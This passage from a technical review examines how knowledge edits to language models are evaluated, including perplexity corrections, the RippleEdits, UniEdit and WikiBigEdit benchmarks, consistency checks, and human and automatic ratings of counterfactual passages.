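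These results may not carry over to counterfactual passages. In reading comprehension, the model is given the passage and must reason about it, whereas an edited model must produce or recognize a fact without first being given it. Editing tests also usually compare scores before and after the edit, so if a synthetic passage is easy for the unedited model too, its ease may cancel out. The more general warning still applies, because reviewers who check only whether a passage states the new fact won't notice when it is too easy.

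### Models predict machine-written text more easily

Machine-written text is usually easier than human writing in a test based on perplexity, because most language models predict it better. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) uses this difference to recognize generated text, to which models in the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families assign systematically lower perplexity.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that, across 200 samples, GPT-2's perplexity averaged 30.2 on machine-written text and 40.0 on human text. The two groups overlapped considerably, with standard deviations of 12.2 and 19.3. A detector based on a ratio of perplexities was right only 50.3% of the time on these samples, so the difference in averages isn't enough to tell who wrote a given passage.

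Different authors may also write about different things. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) largely avoids this problem by having language models rewrite the same personal narratives. GPT-2's perplexity was 22.8 on the originals, 17.7 on GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 on Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 on Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The rewrites are meant to keep the story the same, so most of the drop probably comes from style. The size of the drop depends heavily on which model did the rewriting.

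The effect can be strongest when the same model writes the text and scores it. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) found that models often assigned the lowest perplexity to text they had mostly written themselves and generally assigned higher perplexity to human writing. Human text that the model had revised fell in between.

A tester therefore can't compare the raw perplexity of a human-written passage with that of a synthetic one.

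### Scoring a passage before and after an edit

With the unedited model as the baseline, the improvement on a passage is:

gain = ln(perplexity before / perplexity after)

The gain is the average increase in log probability per token after the edit. A positive gain means that the edit made the passage less surprising. Any difference in style that affects the scores before and after the edit equally cancels out.

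But an edit can also change how well the model predicts a style. Pohl and colleagues measured GPT-2 XL's perplexity on LAMBADA, a set of fiction passages unrelated to the edits. Single edits with LoRA lowered it from 10.63 to 7.33, a gain of 0.37 in mean log-likelihood, while 64 LoRA edits at once raised it to about 30 million. MEMIT barely changed the perplexity in either case.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem and one possible correction. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model on a paragraph written by ChatGPT so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A tester has two other passages that place the tower in Rome, one written by a person and one by ChatGPT. For each passage, the tester makes a copy that places the tower in Paris but is otherwise identical.

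| Passage | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, Rome | 40.0 | 32.0 | 0.223 |
| Human-written, Paris | 36.0 | 36.0 | 0.000 |
| Synthetic, Rome | 24.0 | 16.0 | 0.405 |
| Synthetic, Paris | 21.0 | 17.5 | 0.182 |

Judging by the Rome passages alone, the model seems to have learned the synthetic passage almost twice as well. But the synthetic Paris passage also became easier to predict, even though it contradicts the edit. The model has become better at predicting ChatGPT's style. Subtracting each Paris gain from the matching Rome gain removes this effect:

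- Human-written: 0.223 − 0.000 = 0.223
- Synthetic: 0.405 − 0.182 = 0.223

After the correction, the two passages give the same result, and the apparent advantage of the synthetic one came entirely from style.

The corrected figure measures how far the edit shifted the model's preference from the Paris version to the Rome version. A successful edit should also make the Paris passage less probable, so the figure combines learning that the tower is in Rome with unlearning that it is in Paris. To measure the style effect alone, a tester could use a passage in the same style about an unrelated building. The matched copies also have to differ in every detail that depends on the city, or the Paris copy will contradict itself.

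Padmanabhan and colleagues made a similar check on real data. Distillation lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity on sentences about the new subjects from 31.0 to 25.3, a drop of 0.20 in natural log perplexity. On Wikipedia sentences about other subjects, perplexity fell from 26.1 to 25.6, a drop of 0.02 on the same scale. Better prediction of Wikipedia's general style therefore seems to account for only about a tenth of the improvement. When they distilled the wrong definition with the right continuations, perplexity on the new subjects rose to 33.6.

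Subtraction doesn't correct for length. Suppose an edit raises the probability of the word "Rome" from 1% to 50% and changes nothing else. That token's log probability rises by ln 50, or 3.91. Averaged over a passage, the gain is 0.196 per token for 20 tokens but only 0.020 for 200, so the same edit looks ten times weaker in the longer passage. ECBD avoids most of this dilution by scoring only the hidden words. A tester could similarly score only the words in a counterfactual passage that the edit should change, but would first have to decide which words those are.

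## Which related properties a passage covers

Before scoring the words that an edit should change, a tester has to list the facts related to the edit and decide how the edit should affect each one. Some have no single right answer.

### Three kinds of property

Suppose an edit moves the birthplace of an invented jazz pianist, Greta Moser, from Vienna to Lisbon. Ten of her properties fall into three groups:

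| Must change | Must stay | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Country of birth (Austria to Portugal) | Year of birth | Citizenship |
| River through her city of birth (Danube to Tagus) | Father | First language |
| Birthplace of her son's mother (Vienna to Lisbon) | Instrument | Music school |
| | Record label | |

The open properties depend on why she was born in Lisbon. If her parents were Austrians on a long trip, she could still be an Austrian citizen who grew up speaking German and studied in Vienna. If they had settled in Portugal, all three facts could be different. The edit is consistent with both explanations, just as the Eiffel Tower edit is consistent with the Champ de Mars being in either city.

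Which properties count as open is partly a matter of judgment. Someone who grew up in Lisbon might never have signed with the same record label or even taken up the piano, so a tester who traces the consequences far enough could count the label and the instrument as open too. TAXI's inheritance rule avoided this problem.

### Coverage of a passage and of a set of questions

Coverage is the share of the properties an edit could affect that a passage actually mentions:

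coverage = properties mentioned / properties listed

All ten of Moser's properties count, because a faulty edit can also damage facts that should stay the same. A person might write this short passage as if the edit were true:

"Greta Moser is a jazz pianist born in Lisbon, Portugal, in 1971. Her Austrian parents took her home to Vienna when she was two, so she grew up speaking German and later studied at the conservatory there."

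If a program writes one question for each property whose answer it can work out from a database, it skips the open properties because it has no answer to mark as correct.

| Test | Must change (of 3) | Must stay (of 4) | Open (of 3) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5/10 = 50% |
| Questions | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7/10 = 70% |

The result depends on the list. Without the open properties, the passage covers 3 of 7 (43%) and the questions cover all 7.

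Unlike the questions, the passage tests whether an edited model can fit several facts into one story. Its second sentence explains how someone born in Lisbon came to speak German and study in Vienna. But the passage doesn't show whether the model would give the right river, father or record label. Listing the properties in the prompt helps a passage cover more of them, although LEME's human writer still left out two of the 11 listed for Olu Dara.

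Separate questions can cover every property, but as with the short-form metrics, two answers that are each acceptable can contradict each other. For example, an edited model might say in one answer that Moser spent her whole childhood in Lisbon and in another that she went to primary school in Vienna.

### RippleEdits: questions from hand-written rules

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark with test questions derived from the relations between facts. The paper calls the further changes that an edit implies "ripple effects". In its main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

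The table shows their six criteria, with percentage scores for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on edits to popular subjects. The first score is for editing with ROME, and the second is for putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that".

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | ROME | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is Carminowe's sibling | 22.0 | 57.2 |
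| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | 20.6 | 78.0 |

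The first four criteria concern facts that must change, and the last two concern facts that must stay. None allows for an open property.

A program makes the questions in four steps:

1. It takes a fact from Wikidata.
2. If the edit is to be false, it replaces the object with a random one that occurs with the same relation, for instance making London the capital of France.
3. It applies rules to find which other facts should change and what their new values are. Facts about the subject that don't depend on the edited relation become tests of what should stay the same.
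4. It turns each fact into a sentence with a template.

Cohen and colleagues wrote the rules and templates by hand for 54 relations. For each relation, they listed the others that depend on it. For example, if an edit changes who someone's mother is, their siblings, aunts and uncles may change too.

The paper's examples are inconsistent about whether a new sibling changes a person's mother. In the table, Prince's mother stays the same when he gains a sibling, but the example rule assigns a person the new sibling's mother. Half-siblings can have different mothers, so the mother is better treated as an open property.

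The RippleEdits paper reports 5,000 edits, but its three subsets add up to 4,000. The subsets are 2,000 facts recently added to or changed in Wikidata, 1,000 false edits to randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 false edits to popular ones. The subsets average 19 to 27 questions per edit. The questions cover facts at most two steps from the edit's subject or object.

The researchers checked 200 random questions by hand and judged all of them sound and 98.5% of them grammatical. "Sound" meant that the entities were of the right type, which rules out "The sibling of Lebron James is Los Angeles." The check didn't cover whether the expected answer follows from the edit, so a doubtful rule about mothers could pass.

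Methods that change a model's weights often made the requested edit but not the changes that follow from it. Putting the fact in the prompt worked better overall. ROME also lost unrelated facts, keeping only about a fifth of those about popular subjects in the table.

Popular subjects were also harder for logical generalization, where ROME's score with GPT-J was 5.5%, compared with 53.8% for random subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that more facts depend on an edit to a popular subject. They also examined samples of 200 wrong answers from three models. In at least 68% of each sample, the model gave a new wrong answer or declined to answer rather than repeating the old fact.

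These results come from models released by early 2023, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) keeps its criteria, except that it merges the two kinds of compositionality.

Comparing scores between methods is risky because RippleEdits counts only the edits that succeeded. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used 100 popular edits, but between 18 and 99 of them counted, depending on the model and method. A method that succeeds only on easy edits could look better at handling their consequences. One comparison included only edits that worked under both conditions, and just eight or nine of those had a test of logical generalization.

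### UniEdit: questions from a knowledge graph

Writing rules by hand limits how many relations a benchmark can include. In *UNIEDIT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead sampled small pieces of Wikidata and had a language model turn them into text. Their benchmark has 311,142 edits in 25 fields, from astronomy to sports science, and covers 1,770 relations.

Wikidata is a knowledge graph, a network in which people, places and other things are the nodes and relations are the links. The program builds a test as follows:

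1. It starts with one link. For a generality test, this is the edited fact. For a locality test, it is a different fact, which may share the edit's subject, relation or object.
2. It picks an end of the chain at random and adds a random neighboring fact. It repeats this until the chain has four facts or can't grow, and rejects any fact that would form a loop.
3. It chooses one node as the answer and works out a path that leads there. If a step along the way has several possible results, it cuts the path short, so that the question stays clear.
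4. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, writes a sentence for each fact and merges them into one sentence with the answer missing.

One edit, for example, states that the meteorite Alkali was found in Nevada. The generality test is to give the lowest temperature ever recorded in the place where Alkali was found, and the correct answer is −50 °F. Automated checks then confirm that each prompt contains the subject and points to the right object, and people evaluate the results.

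UniEdit covers a very wide range of subjects but tests very little about each, because every edit comes with one generality test and one locality test. If each test asked about one property, two questions about Greta Moser would cover at most 2 of her 10 properties, or 20%.

Some questions also have too many right answers. One edit places a genetic variant on human chromosome 3, and the model is then tested on naming "the genetic variant located on the same chromosome as MIR1263" (MIR1263 is a gene). Chromosome 3 has many variants, but only the edited one counts as correct. The program avoids ambiguity along the path but not at its end. In another kind of test, the model must say whether two descriptions refer to the same thing. DeepSeek's instructions require the answer always to be yes, so a model that agrees with everything would get all of these right.

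These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. SERAC stores edits in a memory and sends related questions to a small second model.

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| IKE | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |
| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |

ROME and GRACE made most of the edits but essentially didn't improve generality. The scoring was generous, since for most questions each part of the answer only had to be among the model's five most probable tokens. If a question needed other facts the model didn't know, Chen and colleagues temporarily edited those in as well.

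IKE and SERAC did much better on generality, but both had an advantage. IKE's prompts contained examples from UniEdit's training set, and SERAC trained on that set. When SERAC trained on a single field, its generality fell considerably.

Combining several kinds of step in one question usually lowered generality scores but not locality scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that a more complicated sentence makes the edited fact harder to recognize, which hurts performance on questions that depend on the fact and helps on the others.

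UniEdit's edits are facts from Wikidata, so the right answers are already in the database. This makes it a broad test of whether models can use new information, but it doesn't show how to write a passage around a false edit, such as one that falsely says a pianist was born in Lisbon. The writer of such a passage has to decide what else the edit would change.

Both benchmarks find related facts by following relations. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) instead look for Wikipedia articles with similar content. They applied this to unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model, and tested eight methods with 352,961 questions around topics related to biological weapons. Accuracy fell most on topics close to the target and less on more distant ones for nearly all the methods.

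This approach can find damage that no logical rule would predict, such as damage to facts about two researchers whose names often occur together but whose work is unrelated. It also finds false neighbors. For example, the closest article to the one on the herbicide Agent Orange was about an album called *Agent Orange*. Rinberg and colleagues let the user decide how much change is acceptable at each distance, so their questions measure how far a change spreads but not which changes are correct.

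### Probabilities from an idealized agent

Some answers to an open property are more likely than others, even when none is certain. Most people born in Lisbon are Portuguese citizens, so learning that Moser was born there makes Portuguese citizenship more likely. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset that assigns a probability to each such fact.

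The numbers come from an idealized Bayesian agent, a statistical model that updates its probabilities by fixed rules whenever it receives evidence. To know exactly what evidence the language model had seen, the researchers also generated all its training text:

1. They took ten relations from Wikidata and arranged them in five pairs, with one relation influencing the other. Place of birth influences citizenship, for example, and place of education influences occupation.
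2. For each subject and relation, a program wrote ten bare sentences, such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". At least six contained the most likely object, and the rest could contain others.
3. If the influencing fact was known, the program drew the objects from real frequencies in Wikidata, such as the occupations of people who attended the same school.
4. It added statements that a sentence was true or false, and others that used "and", "or" and "not".

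The result was 204 million tokens of text about 100,000 facts. Hase and colleagues trained a small language model (83 million parameters) from scratch on this text and fitted the Bayesian agent to the same text by counting.

The agent calculates Moser's citizenship by considering each possible birthplace:

P(citizenship) = Σ P(citizenship | birthplace) × P(birthplace)

Suppose the text gives these invented frequencies:

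| Born in | Portuguese citizen | Austrian citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 80% | 2% |
| Vienna | 1% | 90% |

The reported tests treat the edit as enough evidence to give the new object a probability of at least 95%. If Lisbon gets 95% and Vienna the remaining 5%, the probability that Moser is Portuguese is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 76%. The probability that she is Austrian is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 6%. A tester can compare these numbers with the edited model's probabilities.

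Hase and colleagues edited the model with LoRA. The model always learned the requested fact, but its accuracy on dependent questions whose most likely answer should have changed fell from 97% to 1%. The average error in its probabilities for those dependent facts rose from 0.34 before the edit to 0.59 after it. One edit changed the writer Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University. The agent's most likely occupation for her changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's didn't.

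The 1% figure may overstate the failure. The agent infers citizenship only from birthplace, so sentences that state Moser's citizenship affect what it infers about everyone born in her city, and count no more for her than for the others. The language model, however, has seen about ten sentences that state her citizenship. Someone who had read ten times that Moser was Austrian could reasonably keep believing it after a correction to her birthplace.

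The artificial world also has only ten relations, and its sentences have almost no grammar and no paraphrases. The researchers paired these relations partly by how often they occur together, so a subject's sport influences its time zone. A model this small also lacks basic logical skills, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that edits to a larger one might spread better to related facts. The dataset is good evidence that a model can learn a fact without adjusting its probabilities for related ones, but weak evidence about how often this happens in models people use.

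### When several worlds fit one edit

Some philosophers' puzzles about counterfactuals apply to model editing. Hase and colleagues ask what country Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau would be from if they were compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. In 1979, the philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the real one, but it is often unclear which world that is. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, the new address could be one of many, with little reason to prefer any of them.

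The objection is that no list of consequences can be correct for such an edit, because the edited fact could be true in different worlds with different consequences. RippleEdits has this problem even in simple cases. Cohen and colleagues expect that moving Rome from Italy to France would change the language spoken there, but if France had annexed Rome last week, the residents would still speak Italian.

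Even the facts in Moser's "must change" column depend on an assumption. Her birth in Lisbon conflicts with her birth in Austria only if Lisbon is in Portugal. Logic alone doesn't forbid a model from removing the conflict by moving Lisbon to Austria, though nobody would accept that. Under theories of belief revision, the beliefs to give up are the ones that explain least, but philosophers have not agreed on a standard for choosing them. For Moser, the choice is easy because moving a capital city would conflict with thousands of other facts. It is hard to decide which beliefs to give up after an edit that makes the moon out of cheese.

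The objection therefore has little force for Moser's country of birth but a lot for her citizenship. There are three main replies.

**Test data can come from real updates.** If a fact has really changed, what actually happened determines the consequences. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduced WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 question-answer pairs drawn from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. A program compares two versions of the database, treats new or altered facts as edits, and pairs each edit with a similar fact that has a different object, to test locality. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini wrote rewordings, including some in the style of a pirate or a detective.

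Some tests combine two updates. If "podcast" is named after the iPod and Apple makes the iPod, the model should be able to name Apple as the maker of the product that podcasts are named after. The program could combine only about 3.9% of the updates this way, so the benchmark provides little information about the consequences of most edits.

Thede and colleagues applied the updates in sequence to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In their detailed results for Llama 2, ROME and MEMIT ruined the model within a few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer but fell back to the unedited model's accuracy within 10,000 edits. The best method left the weights unchanged, stored the question-answer pairs and looked up the two closest ones for each new question. It answered almost all the original questions and 79% of the rewordings correctly, but hardly improved accuracy on questions that combined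 two updates, where it found both necessary facts only 10% of the time.

Using real updates makes it easier to choose between possible worlds, but the answers still need checking. Some changes in Wikidata don't reflect a change in the world, because editors also add old facts, such as the doctoral advisor of the medieval scholar Omar Khayyám. Wikidata can also be out of date on the facts that follow from a change. As with any true edit, the model may already answer correctly before the edit.

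**Asking for probabilities.** A test could accept that Moser is probably Portuguese without requiring it, but the right probability is hard to find. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that a new species is a vertebrate. Few people know how much this should change the probability that it is venomous, and experts could reasonably disagree. If half the experts answered 10% and half 90%, the average of 50% would represent none of them. An agent that counts examples gives an exact answer, but someone must first choose which facts depend on which.

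**A tester can score only consistency**, checking whether a model's answers fit together without deciding which world is right. For instance, the probabilities that a statement is true and that its negation is true should add up to 1. Hase and colleagues used several such checks. One compared the probability the model gave to an object when completing a sentence with the probability it gave to the whole sentence being true. The average gap grew from 0.40 to 0.52 after editing. The model had learned to complete the sentence about Coates's university but didn't rate the completed sentence as true. This result doesn't depend on the Bayesian agent's assumptions.

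Some consistency rules add their own assumptions. Hase and colleagues calculate the probability of "A and B" by multiplying the probabilities of A and B, which is correct only if the two are independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption for two randomly chosen sentences, but not for a person's birthplace and citizenship.

A model can also be perfectly consistent by ignoring the edit and still placing Moser in Vienna, so evaluators need to test separately whether the edit worked. People may struggle to judge consistency, too, since LEME's raters agreed no better than chance on whether a passage contradicted itself.

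For a counterfactual passage, a tester could check the seven properties that must change or stay the same against fixed answers, and judge the three open ones only by whether they fit together. The passage about Moser would do well on the open ones, because her Austrian parents and early move explain both her German and the conservatory in Vienna. If an edited model wrote that she grew up in Lisbon and then that she never left Vienna as a child, it would fail because the two statements contradict each other.

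## What the comparisons show about edited models

Of these studies, only LEME had people rate human-written counterfactual passages alongside text from an edited model. Later studies use newer models and many more tests, but none includes a human-written passage.

### People rate three kinds of text

Rosati and colleagues compared three pairs of passages for each of LEME's 12 edits. They wrote one pair themselves, and Llama-2-7b-chat produced the other two, one after a ROME edit and one without an edit. The human-written passages had the highest average rating on every measure. The ROME-edited model's passages came close only on edit consistency, topicality and internal consistency.

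The unedited model scored better than ROME on most measures. ROME did better on topicality and on edit consistency, where a model without the edit is bound to do badly. So the edit tended to appear in the text, but the writing was otherwise worse.

Three comparisons found no statistically significant difference: human-written versus unedited passages on consistency within a passage and between passages, and human-written versus ROME passages on topicality. Raters barely agreed on these measures, which could hide a real difference, so the results don't show that an edited model stays on topic as well as a person does.

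The survey may also have covered fewer passages than the 12 edits suggest. The students worked in two groups of four, and everyone in a group read the same nine pairs, three from each source. By that description, the raters saw only 18 of the 36 pairs, or six from each source, so one unusual edit could noticeably change an average.

When four of the researchers labeled individual claims instead, the ranking was similar. Human-written passages did best on both the old facts and the new one, and unedited passages also supported more of the old facts than ROME's did. All the differences between sources were significant. Omissions probably contributed, because a passage that omits a fact gets a neutral label, and 37% of all labels were neutral. The human writers had the facts in front of them, so they had less reason to omit any.

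The unedited model is a better baseline than human writing for measuring damage from an edit. Llama may already write less naturally than a person before ROME edits it, in which case some of the gap between the edited model's text and human writing doesn't come from the edit. The human-written passages are most useful for measuring edit consistency, because an unedited model can't provide a good example of an article that describes Olu Dara as an opera singer.

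### An earlier study without human writing

ROME's developers had run their own human evaluation in 2022. Fifteen volunteers compared texts about 50 false edits to GPT-2 XL. For each edit, they saw text from the unedited model, a model edited with ROME, and a model fine-tuned with a limit on weight changes. They picked the best and worst texts for consistency with the new fact, and again for fluency. ROME's text was 1.8 times as likely as the fine-tuned model's to be rated more consistent, but the fine-tuned model's text was 1.3 times as likely as ROME's to be rated more fluent.

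Ranking the edited models' texts without a human-written one for comparison shows which method did best but not whether any of them did well. One edit turned Marián Hossa, a Slovak ice hockey player, into a baseball player. The text produced after editing with ROME described a pitcher with a poor fastball who was the first African American in the major leagues. All three volunteers ranked it first for both consistency and fluency. Neither question covered Hossa's other facts, so the volunteers could not mark the text down for changing them. LEME added a question about old facts, and ROME's weakness showed up there.

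### Automatic ratings of 300 edits

To compare more methods, Rosati and colleagues used DeBERTa, the small model they had trained as an automatic rater. It scored passages for 100 false edits from CounterFact, plus one false and one true edit for each of 100 facts from zsRE. These are the averages on the seven-point scale:

| Model and method | Edit consistency, subject | Edit consistency, related | Factual consistency, subject | Factual consistency, related | Naturalness |
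|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no edit | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2, IKE | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2, MEND | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuning | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| Llama 2, ROME | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4, new fact in the prompt | 5.2 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 7.0 |

ROME and MEMIT made the edit most reliably on Llama 2, but the edited models lost many of the old facts. Rosati and colleagues single out these two methods for factual drift, although fine-tuning caused almost as much drift and produced less natural text. GPT-3.5 rated the methods without training on human ratings. It was more lenient, but its ratings showed the same drop, with factual consistency at 5.7 for unedited subject passages and 3.3 for ROME's.

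Some of this drop may be legitimate, because the survey did not establish which old facts an edit should change, but not all of it is. After an edit that moved Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland, GPT-J edited with MEMIT also described her teacher as Polish. After an edit that moved the metal band Barren Earth to Sydney, a fine-tuned Llama 2 also gave the band new members.

Individual scores vary widely around the averages. ROME averages 5.4 for edit consistency on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so the edit probably worked fully in many passages and hardly at all in others.

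Most of the CounterFact edits also added a fact instead of replacing one. Llama 2 had learned the old fact in only 18% of the sample, and GPT-J in 8%. The missing facts help explain why even the unedited Llama 2 scored only 3.5 for factual consistency. Replacing a known fact was slightly harder than adding a new one. Llama 2 already had the right answer for 58% of zsRE's true edits.

### Why GPT-4 and the human writers can't be compared

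Students rated the naturalness of the human-written passages, whereas GPT-4's passages were scored by DeBERTa, which was trained mostly on GPT-4's own ratings. DeBERTa's agreement with people on naturalness was weak, with an alpha of 0.11. GPT-4's perfect 7.0 for naturalness may therefore show only that its passages meet the standard in GPT-4's own ratings, and not that it writes counterfactual passages as well as people do.

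The two tasks also differed, since GPT-4 had to recall facts that the human writers were given, and its instructions were reworded. Running DeBERTa on the 24 human-written passages wouldn't settle the matter either, because the version that produced these scores was trained on the students' ratings, including their ratings of human-written text.

GPT-4's average of 5.2 for edit consistency also hides a large difference between its scores on true and false edits. It scored 6.8 on zsRE's true edits but 4.5 on CounterFact, where Llama 2 scored higher when edited with ROME (5.6), MEMIT (5.5) or fine-tuning (5.9). In one subject passage, GPT-4 wrote that the Econlockhatchee River can't flow into the Wadbilliga because the Wadbilliga is in Australia, but it treated the claim as true in the related passage. The scores printed for GPT-4 on CounterFact and on zsRE's false edits are identical on all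 nine measures, so one row may be a copy of the other, or both may be an average.

GPT-4, with the new fact in its prompt, was much better than any edited Llama 2 at related passages. But GPT-4 is also a far more capable model, and there are no ratings of it without the new fact, so the table can't show how much of this advantage comes from the editing method.

### Where short answers and passages disagree

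Of the short-form scores, locality and portability had the highest correlation with edit consistency, at only 0.17. Efficacy, which is meant to measure nearly the same thing as edit consistency, reached just 0.10. The results on CounterFact show how far apart the two can be:

| Model and method | Efficacy (%) | Edit consistency of subject passage (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, IKE | 92 | 1.4 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 91 | 1.3 |
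| GPT-J, ROME | 84 | 2.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 78 | 1.8 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 98 | 5.5 |
| Llama 2, ROME | 97 | 5.6 |
| Llama 2, MEND | 49 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuning | 31 | 5.9 |

With IKE, GPT-J gave the new object after 92% of short prompts, but its passages scored barely higher than the 1.1 they scored without an edit. GPT-J had no training in following instructions, so the essay prompt may have contributed to the low scores.

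Fine-tuning on Llama 2 shows the opposite pattern, with low efficacy and the highest edit consistency. One of its passages suggests that consistency may be high because the model repeats the new object throughout the text. After an edit concerning the politician Tony Benn and Boston, the model wrote that Benn was born in Boston "to Boston and Boston". Fine-tuning's naturalness score on these edits was only 3.6.

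Older formulas for scoring longer text did little better. CounterFact's consistency score, which compares vocabulary with Wikipedia articles, correlated at 0.06 with human ratings of factual consistency. Its fluency score, which rewards varied word sequences, correlated negatively with naturalness (−0.57). A general-purpose model that judges whether one sentence follows from another correlated much better with human ratings of edit consistency (0.68).

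### Errors that need a longer text to appear

The lowest-rated passages that Rosati and colleagues read contain several kinds of error that would be invisible in a short answer:

- **A second person with the same name.** An edit moved the birthplace of the French writer Paul Guimard to Russia. Llama 2 with MEMIT described a Russian-born cosplayer called Paul Guimard, born in 1985. The related passage still mentioned the original writer. A short question about Guimard's birthplace could have counted this as a success.
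- **Drifting names.** In one passage, an actor called Delon became Deloy and then Deloyg. In another, the composer Benedetto Marcello acquired parents with the surname Jazz after an edit to his genre.
- **Contradictions between passages.** With IKE, Llama 2 made Guimard the cousin of the writer Benoîte Groult in one passage and her husband in the other.

Even the passages that the researchers chose as good edits contain serious errors. One places Martin Buber's birth in Dhaka, as the edit requires, but then says he founded Merton College, Oxford, in 1952, about seven centuries after its actual founding. A reader who checked only the birthplace would miss this error.

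Hand-written prompts can expose other gaps. In the informal trials of ROME that changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue to French, another edit changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's to English. When a prompt identified her by one of her films instead of her name, the model still answered French. An edit about where cheese comes from had no effect on the French word "fromage", but sometimes affected cheddar, feta or gouda. These trials show that such gaps exist, but they can't establish how common the gaps are, because the results changed with the wording of the prompts and someone looking for failures will tend to choose prompts that produce them.

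LEME's related passages test a similar weakness more systematically, because each starts from something other than the edited subject. ROME's edit consistency on Llama 2 fell from 5.4 on subject passages to 3.5 on related ones, even though a related passage only had to avoid contradicting the edit.

### The same edits under stricter scoring

Edited models can also do much worse on short-form tests when only the scoring changes. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers to questions. The methods succeeded on 38.5% of the questions on average, whereas earlier work had reported about 96%.

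The questions came from QAEdit, a set of 19,249 items that the team built from three widely used question-answering datasets. Harder questions could in principle explain the low result. But under the scoring that editing studies normally use, the same six methods averaged 96.8% on the same questions. The older benchmarks showed a similar drop, averaged here over three models:

| Dataset | Usual scoring (%) | Stricter scoring (%) |
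|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 |

The choice of dataset changes the results by less than one point under the usual scoring and by up to 17 points under the stricter scoring. The choice of scoring changes them by 41 to 57 points.

The usual scoring differs from the other kind in four ways. It uses teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct answer word by word and checks only the model's next word. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model would have started with "Albert", it can still get credit for "Conrad" and "Röntgen". The usual scoring also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, gives partial credit for matching tokens, and asks the question without any instructions.

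Yang and colleagues changed these rules in controlled tests on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions. Arranged in sequence, their results show how the scores fall as each change is added to the ones above it:

| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Add task instructions to the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
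| Let the model continue from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Have GPT-4o-mini judge the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

For every method except GRACE, the largest drop comes from letting the model generate text until it stops on its own. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it, changed the subject or added something false. Some of that drop reflects a failure to stop generating more than a failure to learn the fact. Still, problems that LEME found in whole paragraphs appeared within a few extra words.

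The result matters for counterfactual passages because measuring a passage's probability is also a form of teacher forcing. A model could assign quite a high probability to a passage that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and still never write one like it. A perplexity score therefore can't replace a test in which the model generates its own text.

All these results come from making one edit at a time. After 1,000 consecutive edits on QAEdit, fine-tuning still averaged 40.5% under the stricter scoring, while the other methods averaged about 3%.

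### Adding the word "not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, changed the question instead. They tested nine methods that edit the weights where the model processes the subject's name, including MEMIT and several of its successors. One edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. The model then had to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", for which "English" is now the wrong answer. They also reversed the test by editing with the statement that her language is *not* English and then asking what it is.

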